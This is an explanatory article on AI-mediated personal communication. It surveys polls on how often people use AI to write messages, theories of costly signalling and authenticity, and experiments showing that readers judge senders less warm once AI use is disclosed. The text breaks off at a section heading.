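# How AI Assistance with Personal Messages Affects Trust and Social Norms

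## What AI-mediated communication is and how widely it is used

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages for one of them. The term covers small interventions, such as autocorrect, and large ones, such as a condolence letter that a chatbot writes from a one-line request. Researchers began studying it in the late 2010s, when email programs started to suggest replies, and their work has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. They study whether people trust each other less when software helps write their messages, how recipients judge sincerity, whether people's writing is becoming more alike, and which uses people will accept.

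Suppose Ruth has to cancel dinner with her friend Daniel an hour beforehand. She could write the apology herself: "I'm so sorry, I promised my sister tonight and completely forgot. You've already bought the fish, haven't you?" If Daniel has just texted to ask whether they are still on for seven, she could tap a smart reply, a short ready-made answer suggested by her messaging program, such as "Sorry, can't make it!" She could ask a chatbot to draft an apology, then cut a sentence and add the line about the fish. Or she could have given an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, access to her calendar and messages. The agent finds the clash and sends Daniel an apology in her name, and Ruth reads it the next morning, if at all.

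Ruth is the sender in all four cases, because the message goes out in her name, and Daniel is the recipient. He could receive the same words each time, but the cases differ in how the message was written and in what Daniel believes about that.

### What counts, and how cases differ

The standard definition of AI-mediated communication comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), published a few years before ChatGPT was released. It requires that a computational agent act for a communicator "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages to accomplish communication or interpersonal goals". An "agent" here is any program that takes in information and acts to get the best expected outcome, however it works internally, so the definition covers both a grammar checker and a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Researchers still use this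 definition. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) quotes it, and *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of AI and well-being, gives a plain-language version.

The definition excludes conversations with Siri or Alexa, which do not represent another person, but it includes a bot that chats with thousands of voters on a candidate's behalf. Hancock and colleagues also excluded algorithms that only sort or rank what people see, such as news feeds and email filters, because including them would make the category too large to study. Advice is a borderline case. If Ruth asks a chatbot whether she owes Daniel an apology, the chatbot has not yet written or changed a message, though its answer may determine what she sends.

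Cases within the definition vary along several dimensions, including magnitude and autonomy. Magnitude is how much the system changes, from fixing a spelling error to producing the whole text. Autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. A smart reply has high magnitude in one sense, since the software wrote every word, but low autonomy, since Ruth picked it from a short list and could have ignored the list. Hancock and colleagues therefore judged that smart replies leave the sender substantial control. Their examples of higher autonomy were automatic birthday wishes, scheduling and online dating conversations. They described these mostly as future uses, but agents that can send messages themselves now exist.

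They also listed the medium (text, audio or video), whether the exchange happens in real time, and the optimization goal, which is the outcome the system is tuned to produce. A tool might be designed to make a sender seem attractive, trustworthy, funny or dominant. One product of the time, Crystal, used a recipient's social media profile to tell senders how that person liked to be addressed. In Ruth's case, a tool tuned for speed would produce a different apology to Daniel than one tuned for warmth, and she might not know which kind she was using.

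Their last dimension is role orientation, which is whether the system helps the sender or the recipient. Most discussion concerns senders, but recipients have help too. Daniel's phone might condense Ruth's four sentences to "Can't make dinner, apologizes", which removes the part that took effort. He might paste her message into a chatbot and ask if she sounds annoyed. Hancock and colleagues expected tools that would claim to detect social cues, emotions and even lies for the recipient. Translation can help both people at once. Tools on the recipient's side can change what Daniel reads even if Ruth wrote the message entirely by herself, and she has no way to tell.

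This list of dimensions does not include whether the recipient knows that AI was involved, a variable that later research relies on heavily. The 2020 article treats it separately, as a question for research on design.

### Actual use, perceived use and disclosure

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) found only a weak link between actual use of AI, meaning what the sender did, and perceived use, meaning what the recipient thinks the sender did. In the study, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app, and the researchers randomly decided who could use smart replies. Nobody could see whether an incoming message was a smart reply. Afterwards each person rated how often their partner had used them, from "never" to "always". These ratings correlated with actual use at only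 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in what people believed.

Smart replies are short and generic, so they may be unusually hard to spot, and people who know each other well might do better than these strangers did. Even so, the result shows why actual and perceived use have to be measured separately: a recipient can miss AI help or suspect a sender who typed every word. In the same experiment, actual and perceived use were associated with opposite opinions of the partner. Experiments that attach an AI label to a message therefore test the effect of a belief about the sender, and their results do not predict those of experiments that secretly give senders an assistant, which mainly test what the assistant does to the words.

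People are not very confident that they can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, 25% thought they could always or usually tell, 28% answered "rarely" or "never", and 20% were not sure.

Disclosure means telling the recipient, by a label or in words, that AI helped to write a message, which would bring perceived use into line with actual use. The label that Khadpe and colleagues showed their participants read "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Such a label doesn't indicate how much AI contributed, so it fits a corrected comma and a fully generated apology equally well. Outside experiments, disclosure has been uncommon. Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020 that AI involvement commonly went undisclosed, with the other person presumably assuming that the sender wrote the message, and Hohenstein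 and colleagues described most systems the same way in 2023.

Khadpe and colleagues distinguish AI tools embedded in a communication program, such as smart replies, from third-party tools such as ChatGPT. A messaging company could label what its own assistant writes, but it generally cannot see that Ruth composed her text with a third-party tool and pasted it in, so disclosure then depends on Ruth.

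### Trust, warmth and norms

Interpersonal trust is the willingness to depend on another person when that person could let you down and you cannot check in advance. For example, Daniel trusts Ruth if he buys fish for next week's dinner because of her promise. Studies in this field often measure how trustworthy someone seems, which is slightly different. People usually trust those they rate as trustworthy, but someone can give a friend a low rating and still lend them money.

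Warmth is the judgement that a person means well. Khadpe and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in social psychology, describe it as a judgement of moral character that includes trustworthiness, kindness and friendliness. Competence is the judgement that a person can act on their intentions. According to the research they review, people judge warmth first, and it affects how they feel and behave towards someone more than competence does. An apology polished with AI could make Ruth look both more capable and less caring.

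Both are judgements of the sender, which can differ from judgements of the message. A hasty text full of typos may irritate Daniel while leaving him quite sure that Ruth is a good friend. He can also admire the chatbot's prose and think less of her for sending it. Some experiments measure judgements of the text and others measure judgements of the person, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

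A social norm is a shared belief about conduct. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people usually do ("everyone runs their emails through ChatGPT now"), and an injunctive norm is a belief about what people ought to do ("you don't let a machine write to a grieving friend"). The two can conflict for years, as they do with speeding. Descriptive norms about AI use can also be wrong, because undisclosed use is hard to observe. People may underestimate it because their friends rarely admit to it, or overestimate it because they take bland email for AI writing.

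### How common the practice is

In a February 2026 YouGov poll of 2,442 US adults, 13% said they had used an AI feature inside a messaging app to draft a message in the previous month, and 13% had used one to rewrite or edit a message. Eight percent had used AI to generate suggested replies, 7% to translate messages, and 7% to summarize chat threads. The last two uses can help the reader. One person may have used AI in several of these ways, so the percentages cannot be added together. Two-thirds of respondents, and 78% of baby boomers and older people, had used no built-in AI feature. Among Generation Z, 22% had used AI to rewrite or edit messages, compared with 13% overall.

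The 13% figure is probably the best available measure for text messages, since it excludes email and documents. It counts people, not messages, so someone who drafted one text with AI is weighted the same as someone who drafted a hundred. It misses anyone who copied a text from a separate chatbot, and it may miss some people who tap smart replies without thinking of them as AI. But people also use messaging apps to write to colleagues, landlords and plumbers, so not all of the 13% were writing to friends or family.

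Estimates for email are higher and less consistent. In YouGov's April poll, 20% of adults said they had ever used AI to write an email to someone. Cheddar reported that a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that about a third use AI for help writing emails. The wording may explain much of the gap, because "help" includes a quick grammar check and "write" suggests more. Both polls measure how many people use AI, not how many emails they use it for, and neither separates personal email from work email.

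The April poll also gives some idea of how much senders hand over. YouGov found that 41% of adults use AI tools to help them write, nearly half of them only "rarely". It asked people who write with AI what they had used it for:

- 45% had reworded specific sentences or phrases.
- 38% had it write parts of documents or messages.
- 22% had it write entire documents or messages, which they then edited and sent.
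- 14% had it write entire documents or messages, which they sent without editing.

The last figure works out to about 6% of all adults. People who sent text without editing it may still have read it, and the question does not separate messages from documents or work from private life. Still, the result suggests that light revision was more common than full delegation.

Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), based on a poll of 2,000 US adults in December 2025, gives a much larger number. It states that 45% use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts, and calls this the most common use outside the workplace. The question is about private life, though it groups private texts with public posts. The 45% makes more sense as a share of AI users than of all adults, though this is a guess. If it covered all adults, it would exceed the 41% in the YouGov poll who use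 AI for any kind of writing, including for work. Verasight found that 64% of adults had used AI in the past month, and 45% of those would be about 29% of adults, which is much closer to the other polls.

Company data count messages instead of people. Hohenstein and colleagues cite the oldest such figure, an estimate that algorithmic responses made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail in 2017. It dates from the period of one-tap replies, before chatbots could draft a letter, so it can't be used to estimate present use.

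The usual source on ChatGPT use is OpenAI's 2025 study of its users' conversations. TechSpot reported from it that "personal writing or communication" made up 8% of use, behind editing or critiquing text that the user supplies, at 10.6%. TechSpot's article describes these as shares of people, but they are shares of the messages that users type to ChatGPT, not of messages to other people. A user might type five requests to get one apology, or ask for a draft and never send it. The "personal" category also includes help with emails and social media posts, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, so it is broader than its name suggests. But an apology that a user wrote and pasted in for polishing would count as editing. The share of use that involves personal messages could therefore be higher or lower than 8%.

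OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users and that writing was still among its leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026 and excludes enterprise accounts, shows that writing comes up more often in work conversations than in others. A change in the total for writing could therefore come entirely from work use. None of these sources measures the share of personal messages that AI helped to write.

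## Theories of why it matters who wrote a message

When Ruth sends Daniel an apology, he cares who wrote it as well as what it says. Some theories explain this by treating the message as evidence about Ruth, because a thoughtful apology suggests that she cares and AI help weakens that inference. According to other theories, an apology is something Ruth has to do herself, so AI help can spoil it even if Daniel already knows that she cares. Both kinds of theory imply that something is wrong with a love letter that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request, so we can't use cases like that to decide which kind is right.

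### Effort as a costly signal

Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973, can explain why someone might sensibly take a degree in a subject they will never use. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but if capable students find the degree easier, finishing it is evidence of ability. A signal like this works only if people without the ability would lose more by faking it than they would gain.

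*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) applies the theory to writing. It defines a "mental proof" as an observable act that gives others good grounds for believing something about a person's mind. Ruth's apology could be a mental proof because she has already been thinking about Daniel's ruined evening, so writing it takes her less effort than it would take an indifferent person. Or it could take anyone the same half hour, which only someone who values the friendship would give. Mental effort can serve as proof because each person has one brain and limited attention. With a chatbot, a sender can produce a similar paragraph in a few seconds.

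An example with invented numbers shows how this affects Daniel's judgement. Suppose he thinks Ruth is as likely to care about him as to be indifferent. Suppose also that, in her position, 70% of caring people and 20% of indifferent people would send a thoughtful apology. Out of 100 people of each kind, 70 caring and 20 indifferent people would send one. Since 70 of these 90 apologies come from people who care, an apology from Ruth should raise his estimate of the chance that she cares from 50% to 78%.

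Now suppose AI makes apologizing so easy that 60% of indifferent people do it, while the figure for caring people stays at 70%. Of the 130 apologies, 70 come from people who care, so Daniel's estimate rises only to 54%. Silence also becomes less informative. Without an apology, his estimate falls only to 43%, compared with 27% before.

How much an act still signals depends on how AI changes the effort it takes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if AI makes the act as easy for everyone as it already was for some people, it no longer distinguishes those people from the rest. If AI halves the effort for both groups, some difference remains.

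This account also predicts a loss for people who never use AI. Suppose Ruth wrote every word herself. Daniel can't see that, so he has to treat her apology as one of the 130, and she gets the 54% although she did the work that used to earn 78%. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give a simple formula for a recipient's impression under this uncertainty:

$$I_U = p_H I_H + p_{AI} I_{AI}$$

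Here $I_H$ is the impression of someone known to have written the message alone, $I_{AI}$ is the impression of someone known to have generated it, and each $p$ is the probability the recipient assigns to that case. In the example, 90 of the 130 apologies are unaided, and 78% of those come from caring people. If only indifferent people use AI, none of the other 40 apologies come from caring people, and the weighted average is again 54%. As recipients grow more suspicious that messages are AI-generated, their impression of every sender moves towards their impression of a known AI user.

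In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) reach a similar conclusion through philosophical argument. They argue that people can't escape the effects of AI assistance by not using it, because recipients who can't verify authorship will distrust and undervalue honest writing too. They also expect some people to give up, such as a man who writes his partner clumsy poems and starts to worry that everyone else's are better. They allow that clumsiness might be valued for a while as a sign of human work, though users can also ask a chatbot to include mistakes.

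The predicted loss depends on recipients thinking about AI when they read a message and having some doubt about the sender. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may overlook the possibility of AI use unless something brings it to mind. Doubt matters because a recipient who already trusts the sender has little confidence to lose. If Daniel has known Ruth for twenty years and starts out 95% sure that she cares, then with the same figures his confidence rises to 99% without AI and 96% with it, a small difference. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore expect the most harm where trust is low and recipients can't rely on the sender's reputation, as between strangers. An apology is a partial exception because the sender has just given the recipient a reason for doubt.

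Wojtowicz and DeDeo think an apology shows understanding as well as effort. They borrow the idea of a "proof of knowledge" from cryptography, where it means convincing someone that you know something by doing what would be very hard to do without that knowledge. A good apology describes what happened, acknowledges the harm and admits that the conduct broke a norm, which is hard to do without understanding the other person's position. Ruth's line about the fish shows that she understands what Daniel lost when she cancelled. They hold that an apology fails if it either misunderstands the offence or looks effortless.

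A chatbot told only that Ruth wants to cancel dinner can't mention the fish. An agent with access to her messages could find that detail, so this second proof weakens as assistants get access to more information about their users' lives. It should be more reliable in conversation, where Daniel can ask something Ruth did not prepare for.

The same reasoning applies to messages that don't express affection. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, does not want AI-written emails about philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports his argument that expert authorship is itself evidence that the view in a text deserves thought. Readers with limited time need this evidence before they work through the argument, so the quality of the text alone cannot replace it.

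### Signal diagnosticity

In the example above, only indifferent people used AI. If Daniel believed that, a label disclosing AI help would prove to him that Ruth was indifferent. But suppose 30 of the 70 caring senders used AI as well, alongside the 40 indifferent ones. Then 43% of the labelled apologies would come from people who care, and the label would leave Daniel almost as unsure as before he read the apology. So a label can count against the sender or merely cancel the good impression the message would have made, depending on who recipients think uses AI.

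Khadpe and colleagues set out to discover which of these happens. Their explanation rests on diagnosticity, which is how strongly a message separates one kind of sender from another in the recipient's mind. They measured it with a signal-validity score that psychologists developed in the 1980s. Participants rate, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely), whether a warm person would ever communicate in a given way, and whether a cold person would. Then:

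$$\text{validity for warmth} = \frac{\text{rating for a warm person}}{\text{rating for a warm person} + \text{rating for a cold person}}$$

Their worked example uses honesty instead of warmth, and the act is stealing from a roommate's wallet. If someone rates the likelihood of stealing at 1 for an honest person and 6 for a dishonest person, the act scores 1/(1+6), or 0.14, for honesty and 0.86 for dishonesty. A score of 0.5 means the act doesn't help distinguish honest people from dishonest ones. The formula matches the calculation for Daniel with an even starting estimate, 0.7/(0.7+0.2) = 0.78, although a rating on a nine-point scale is only a rough stand-in for a probability.

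Khadpe and colleagues propose that people expect thanking and apologizing to come easily to warm people, and bragging and blaming to come easily to cold people. An unaided message therefore seems to reflect the sender's character, whether good or bad, and AI help should blur both impressions. The costly-signal account, by contrast, gives little reason to think that AI help would change what a brag reveals, because bragging requires no sacrifice.

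Their two studies, with 399 participants in all, were vignette experiments, in which people judge an imagined situation. Participants pictured a friend, John, who belonged to the same neighborhood organization. One of them had planned a fair using the other's suggestions, and a community meeting had criticized the plan. John then sent a text that either apologized for his suggestions or blamed the participant's. Some participants saw the text with an AI label and others saw it without one. GPT-4 had written all the texts, so the wording was the same with or without the label.

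The first study measured diagnosticity in 119 people, about 30 in each of four groups. The apology scored 0.75 for warmth without a label and 0.50 with one. The blaming message scored 0.39, on the cold side, without a label and also 0.50 with one. On average, then, the label removed all the information that either message carried about John. The change was statistically significant for the apology but not for the blaming message.

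In the second study, the researchers asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7, and added a message of thanks and a brag about a successful fair. They registered their predictions in advance.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

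The drops in warmth for thanks and apologies were significant, and the small rises for brags and blame were not. If people took AI use as proof of a cold or calculating character, John should have lost warmth whatever he sent. He had room to lose it, since 4.08 is near the middle of the scale. Instead, the label narrowed the average gap between the two kind messages and the two unkind ones from about 1.6 points to about 0.5, as one would expect if it made each message weaker evidence about John.

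The results are less clear on whether both effects were present. With about 35 people per group, the study can rule out a fall in ratings for brags and blame as large as the one for apologies, but not a fall of 0.3 points. A mild dislike of AI use could also have offset part of the rise that weaker evidence should produce in those ratings. Ratings for kind messages did fall much further than ratings for unkind messages rose.

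Participants' explanations fit the milder reading. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 people who saw a label why John had used AI, and tagged 145 reasons in their answers. Of these, 73 were help with finding the right words, 30 were a sensitive topic, 22 were lack of time and only 9 were disregard for the recipient. The researchers counted the 11 mentions of laziness as remarks about competence, which is debatable, because a friend who is too lazy to write an apology may not care much. Adding them to the 9 still gives only 20. Most participants seem to have imagined a well-meaning John who struggled to express himself. Across all four messages, the label lowered his rated competence from 4.70 to 4.09.

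All the participants were in the United States, and none had a real friendship at stake. Someone whose spouse has just sent them an apology written by a chatbot may be less charitable than a participant explaining the behavior of a fictional character named John.

### What an apology requires of the speaker

Suppose Daniel is certain that Ruth cares, so he doesn't need her message as evidence. Many people would still think she owes him an apology she wrote herself. The philosophical account tries to explain why.

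A speaker uses words to admit fault when apologizing and to take on an obligation when promising. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT cannot make promises or assertions because it lacks the knowledge, beliefs and intentions these require. *Beyond bullshit* similarly argues that chatbots that apologize to their own users produce the wording of an apology without being moral agents who could mean it. Neither argument settles Ruth's case, because she, not the chatbot, is apologizing to Daniel, and she may mean every word.

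Robbins and Blundell think this is not enough. They compare using AI to sending your mother to apologize to your partner because she is better at it, and conclude that neither a mother nor an algorithm can apologize for you. But the comparison is loose, because the mother speaks for herself and her child may feel nothing. If Ruth reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it, she has at least taken responsibility for its content.

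On one view, a message can be the sender's own even if someone or something else wrote it. Quinn White, a Harvard philosopher who studies the ethics of love, defended this view for wedding vows in *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*: "What makes it mine to say is that I say it". Vows suit this view well because many couples repeat a standard text, and the commitment lies in saying it before witnesses. Danaher made a similar argument about private messages in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, written before ChatGPT. He imagined asking an AI assistant to send his partner three affectionate texts at random times during the week. If the texts convey what he feels, he argued, automating their delivery doesn't make them insincere.

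Danaher took more seriously another objection, from the technology critic Evan Selinger, that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment. Danaher agreed, but only for some messages. A text confirming safe arrival is valuable for its information, and "I love you" may be valuable for its sincerity, its effect or the attention behind it, depending on the occasion. He also noticed that people say "I love you too" without thinking. If conscious attention is what counts, that habit should trouble us as much as an app does, but it doesn't trouble most people.

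Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, argues that endorsement falls short. In his example, Jamie has quarrelled with a partner, Kia, and pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT. Jamie reviews the replies, which match what Jamie wants to say but are better than Jamie could have written, and sends them. The quarrel ends. Battisti considers three explanations of what is wrong and finds each incomplete:

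- Jamie hid the use of ChatGPT, but Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had admitted it.
- Jamie made too little effort, but some people settle quarrels effortlessly and do nothing wrong.
- Jamie wasn't committed to the relationship, but an awkward person may look for help because the relationship matters.

Battisti's own explanation is that some duties in a relationship require a particular person. If it is your turn to mow the lawn, you can pay a gardener, because all that matters is that the lawn gets mown. If your partner's sister has died, you can't pay a psychologist to console your partner for you, even though the psychologist would do it better. He thinks seeking forgiveness is also a duty you can't hand to someone else. The person must go through the thinking and feeling that produce the act, and the act must fit the character their partner has come to know. A chatbot trained on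 all of Jamie's old messages might imitate that character perfectly, but Jamie would still have skipped the thinking and feeling.

People have always asked friends for advice after a quarrel, and Battisti considers this harmless when it helps Jamie understand what happened. He says a chatbot can help in the same way. A friend who dictates the text creates the same problem as ChatGPT, but AI makes the problem more common because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse. Battisti also distinguishes degrees of help. Correcting grammar differs from composing the message, and translation may help couples who do not share a first language.

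The disagreement with White and Danaher is about whether finding the words is part of apologizing. Users are divided too. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI in romantic communication, describes many who say the feelings are theirs and AI only helps with phrasing, and others who think the work of expressing those feelings is what makes a message authentic. Battisti seems right about a person who has not yet worked out what went wrong, since people often work that out by trying to write the apology. His argument is weaker if Jamie spent a sleepless night thinking it through and then couldn't phrase it, because only the drafting is missing from the process he requires.

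### When silence about AI deceives

A sender can mean a message sincerely and still mislead the recipient about where it came from. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) give the example of a eulogy in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, a June article from Macquarie University. A woman's old friend speaks movingly at her funeral, and the woman's child later learns that AI wrote the speech. The child may have been right that the friend wished the dead woman well, but was wrong to believe that the speech expressed those wishes. By presenting the generated words as her own, the friend implied that she had written them as well as endorsed them.

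Sahebi and Montefiore compare the friend who stays silent about using AI for a eulogy with someone who tidies meeting notes with AI and accepts a colleague's praise for their clarity. The colleague also forms a false belief, but little depends on it. They call the silence objectionable in both cases but arguably permissible for the notes. It may be permissible for the eulogy too, if the friend was too overcome by grief to write anything in time. They argue that people should generally disclose AI use unless it is trivial, which depends on context. Writers aren't normally expected to mention a spell-checker, for example, but using one in a spelling bee would not be trivial.

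One difficulty is that they define deception, roughly, as trying to make someone believe what you know to be false, but in their examples the speaker only lets a false belief stand. Danaher, who thought deception usually involves active intent, would probably say that a sender who never thought about the matter did not deceive anyone. It is harder for senders of intimate messages to claim they never thought about it. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI for messages to loved ones than when they imagined writing the messages themselves.

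The rule also depends on what recipients assume. If everyone came to expect AI help with apologies, Ruth's silence would no longer mislead Daniel, and she would have nothing to confess. But he still could not tell a caring apology from an indifferent one.

### Cards, poems and ghostwriters

People accepted the use of other people's words long before chatbots. They sign printed sympathy cards, copy out poems for people they love and listen to presidents read speeches someone else wrote. If none of this is insincere, it's hard to see why generated text should be. Prindle Institute (2023) adds that much emotional writing follows a social script, and that chatbots make the script more noticeable by writing it well.

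The greeting-card reply works against the view that sincere words must be original, but Battisti explicitly does not hold that view. It is weaker against the other accounts, because nobody mistakes a printed verse for the sender's own writing. The recipient knows roughly how much money and effort a card took, and takes it as a modest sign of sympathy. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) argues that people understand a sympathy card as a way of saying that the sender cares, while AI condolences have no settled, shared meaning yet and may suggest detachment. That could change as the practice becomes familiar.

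Ghostwriting is a closer parallel, because the audience may not know about it. *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Michael Sandel discussed websites that sold ready-made wedding toasts for $19.95. He noted that nobody blames a president for employing speechwriters, but a toast is an expression of friendship, and a bought one may move people partly because they believe the best man wrote it. Debra Satz objected to Sandel's wider argument about markets in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. She argued that, outside a few cases such as friendship, selling a thing has little to do with how people value it, and that a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth. By the same reasoning, a groom might treasure a toast that he knew his friend had bought, but this does not justify a best man in letting everyone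 think he wrote it.

The Prindle Institute also describes someone who reuses an old love letter for a new partner. The sender wrote it with real effort and feeling, but most recipients would still be hurt. The costly-signal account easily explains this, since the effort is evidence of love for somebody else. An authorship requirement can explain it only by adding that the writer must have been thinking of this recipient. Battisti's version does this, since he says that an apology must grow out of the relationship with the partner.

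All these accounts predict that people will judge AI use most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Collins reports this pattern in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. The accounts differ on the cases below.

| Case | Costly signal | Diagnosticity | Authenticity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brag or blaming message with an AI label | Little change | Sender seems less cold | No duty to write it personally | No objection, because the recipient knows |
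| A labelled AI apology on which the sender clearly spent hours | Much of the value returns | Value returns if readers think that warm people do this more often | Falls short if AI did the thinking | No objection |
| An unaided apology when recipients suspect hidden AI use | Loses value | Loses value | Meets the duty, though the recipient may doubt it | Sender does no wrong |
| A hidden AI apology to someone already sure that the sender cares | Little lost | Little lost | Falls short | Deceptive if the recipient assumes that the sender wrote it |

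## Experiments in which recipients know that AI was used

To measure how knowing about AI use changes readers' opinions of a sender, researchers usually show the same message, such as an apology, to separate groups and tell each group something different about who wrote it. They use separate groups because a reader's first judgment of a message could influence a second one. The disclosure penalty is the amount by which readers think less of the sender when they know that AI was used.

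The studies use different rating scales, so this section gives some results in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around their average. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large.

### Profiles and emails before ChatGPT

The earliest of these experiments tested trust in strangers on Airbnb. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked American online workers to imagine booking a room and to rate the trustworthiness of ten hosts from 0 to 100 based on their profiles. Real hosts had written all the profiles. But a randomly chosen group first watched a video of an invented AI system that turned a Facebook page into a host profile, and believed that this system had written every profile they read. Among the 389 people who passed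 the attention checks, both groups gave the same average rating, 66.64.

Next, the researchers told about 200 new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts had written others, without telling them which were which. This time, participants trusted profiles less when they suspected AI had written them. For profiles that earlier readers had found trustworthy, trust ratings were 2.5 points lower for each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". This doesn't prove that suspicion causes distrust, since a reader who dislikes a host may conclude that AI wrote the profile.

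A randomized experiment with 208 people addressed that problem. It used 30 new host profiles, half of which people in a pretest had found AI-like. Readers who thought hosts had written every profile rated the AI-like ones 1.8 points higher than the others. Readers who believed the set was mixed, and saw the AI-like profiles labelled as generated, rated them 2.5 points lower than the others. The total change of just over 4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of it came from ratings of the profiles labelled as regular, which were about 2 points higher, although that increase was not statistically significant.

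Jakesch and colleagues found that people mistrust profiles they know or suspect are AI-generated, but only when they see them alongside human-written ones. They called this the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner*. They argue that readers notice authorship when it differs between hosts, but that it gives them no reason to prefer one host to another when every host uses AI. Uncertainty about authorship can't be the cause, because people also mistrusted profiles that were clearly labelled as AI-generated.

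*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists later demonstrations of the effect in chats, online dating and email, but uses the name for any loss of trust when people suspect AI. For email, at least, trust seems to fall even without a mix of AI and human writing. Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, gave 147 online workers 12 emails to read, all written by the researchers. They told a third of the workers that the senders had written the emails, a third that the senders had used a "smart auto-complete system", and a third that an advanced AI system had written them on the senders' behalf. Each worker saw the same label on every email. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows.

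| What readers believed | Practical emails, such as a product inquiry | Social emails, such as a party invitation | Emotional emails, such as condolences for a pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender wrote it | 3.40 | 3.93 | 4.59 |
| Sender had help from auto-complete | 3.21 | 3.81 | 4.42 |
| AI wrote it | 3.12 | 3.71 | 4.18 |

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the full AI label reduced trust most for the most personal emails. Ratings fell by 0.41 points for emotional emails, 0.28 for practical ones and 0.22 for social ones. Liu and colleagues stress a different result, which surprised them. Even when readers believed that AI had written the email, they trusted more personal emails more, for example condolences more than a product inquiry. But trust rose in the same way for emails labeled as human-written, and readers answered different questions about each kind of email. For the product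 inquiry they judged, among other things, whether the customer would buy, and for the condolences whether the sender was really concerned. It is therefore safer to compare the labels within one kind of email than to compare different kinds.

A uniform label lowered trust here but not on Airbnb, possibly because people have their own standard for an email from a friend and can judge the email against it without seeing a human-written one for comparison. Few people have such a standard for an unknown landlord's profile.

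Liu and colleagues also interviewed ten university students who had taken the survey. All ten called AI inappropriate for highly personal emails, but they explained their ratings almost entirely by tone and detail. One said they had forgotten the label because the messages "felt quite natural".

### Love letters, apologies and other personal writing

Most evidence on intimate messages is more recent. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people who had used tools such as ChatGPT for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. The researchers also varied whether the person used AI as a tool or handed over the whole task, and whether they acknowledged using it.

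Participants often thought less of people who used AI, and much less when the task was personal. They saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. Using AI to save effort on practical tasks did not consistently lower their opinion of the person's character. Participants also thought less of the work itself, such as a letter written with AI.

Claessens and colleagues found that the penalty for personal messages persisted when users finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. Collins adds that it persisted when the writing was good. (Persisting is not the same as staying equally large, so honesty or a good reason may still help somewhat.)

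Deception can't fully explain the penalty for using AI if people who disclose their use are penalized too, though hiding it may be worse. Dislike of laziness can't fully explain it either, because people were criticized far less for saving effort on code than on vows. Claessens and colleagues attribute the penalty to readers inferring from the missing effort that the words are less the sender's own and that the sender cares less. This fits both the costly-signal and authenticity accounts of why authorship matters.

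Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came closer to measuring what happens when readers learn about AI use afterwards. They recruited 261 people in Japan, who each read four texts and rated the supposed author of each. After each rating, the researchers told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted the relevant sentences and asked for a new rating. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light corrections by a Japanese speaker. The 18 texts covered six purposes of writing and included a thank-you letter, a note to a friend in hospital, a diary entry, an encyclopedia article and a prose poem.

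After disclosure, participants generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and the ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing. They attributed the change to a loss of human sincerity, the author's reduced effort and AI being out of place in that kind of text. A weakness of the design is that asking people the same questions just before and after disclosure encourages them to change their answers. From their second text on, participants could also expect the disclosure. The 0% condition provides some check on these effects. With only five ratings for each of the 198 combinations of text and percentage, the study is better suited to showing broad patterns than to finding a percentage at which readers start to object.

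### How much help, and with what

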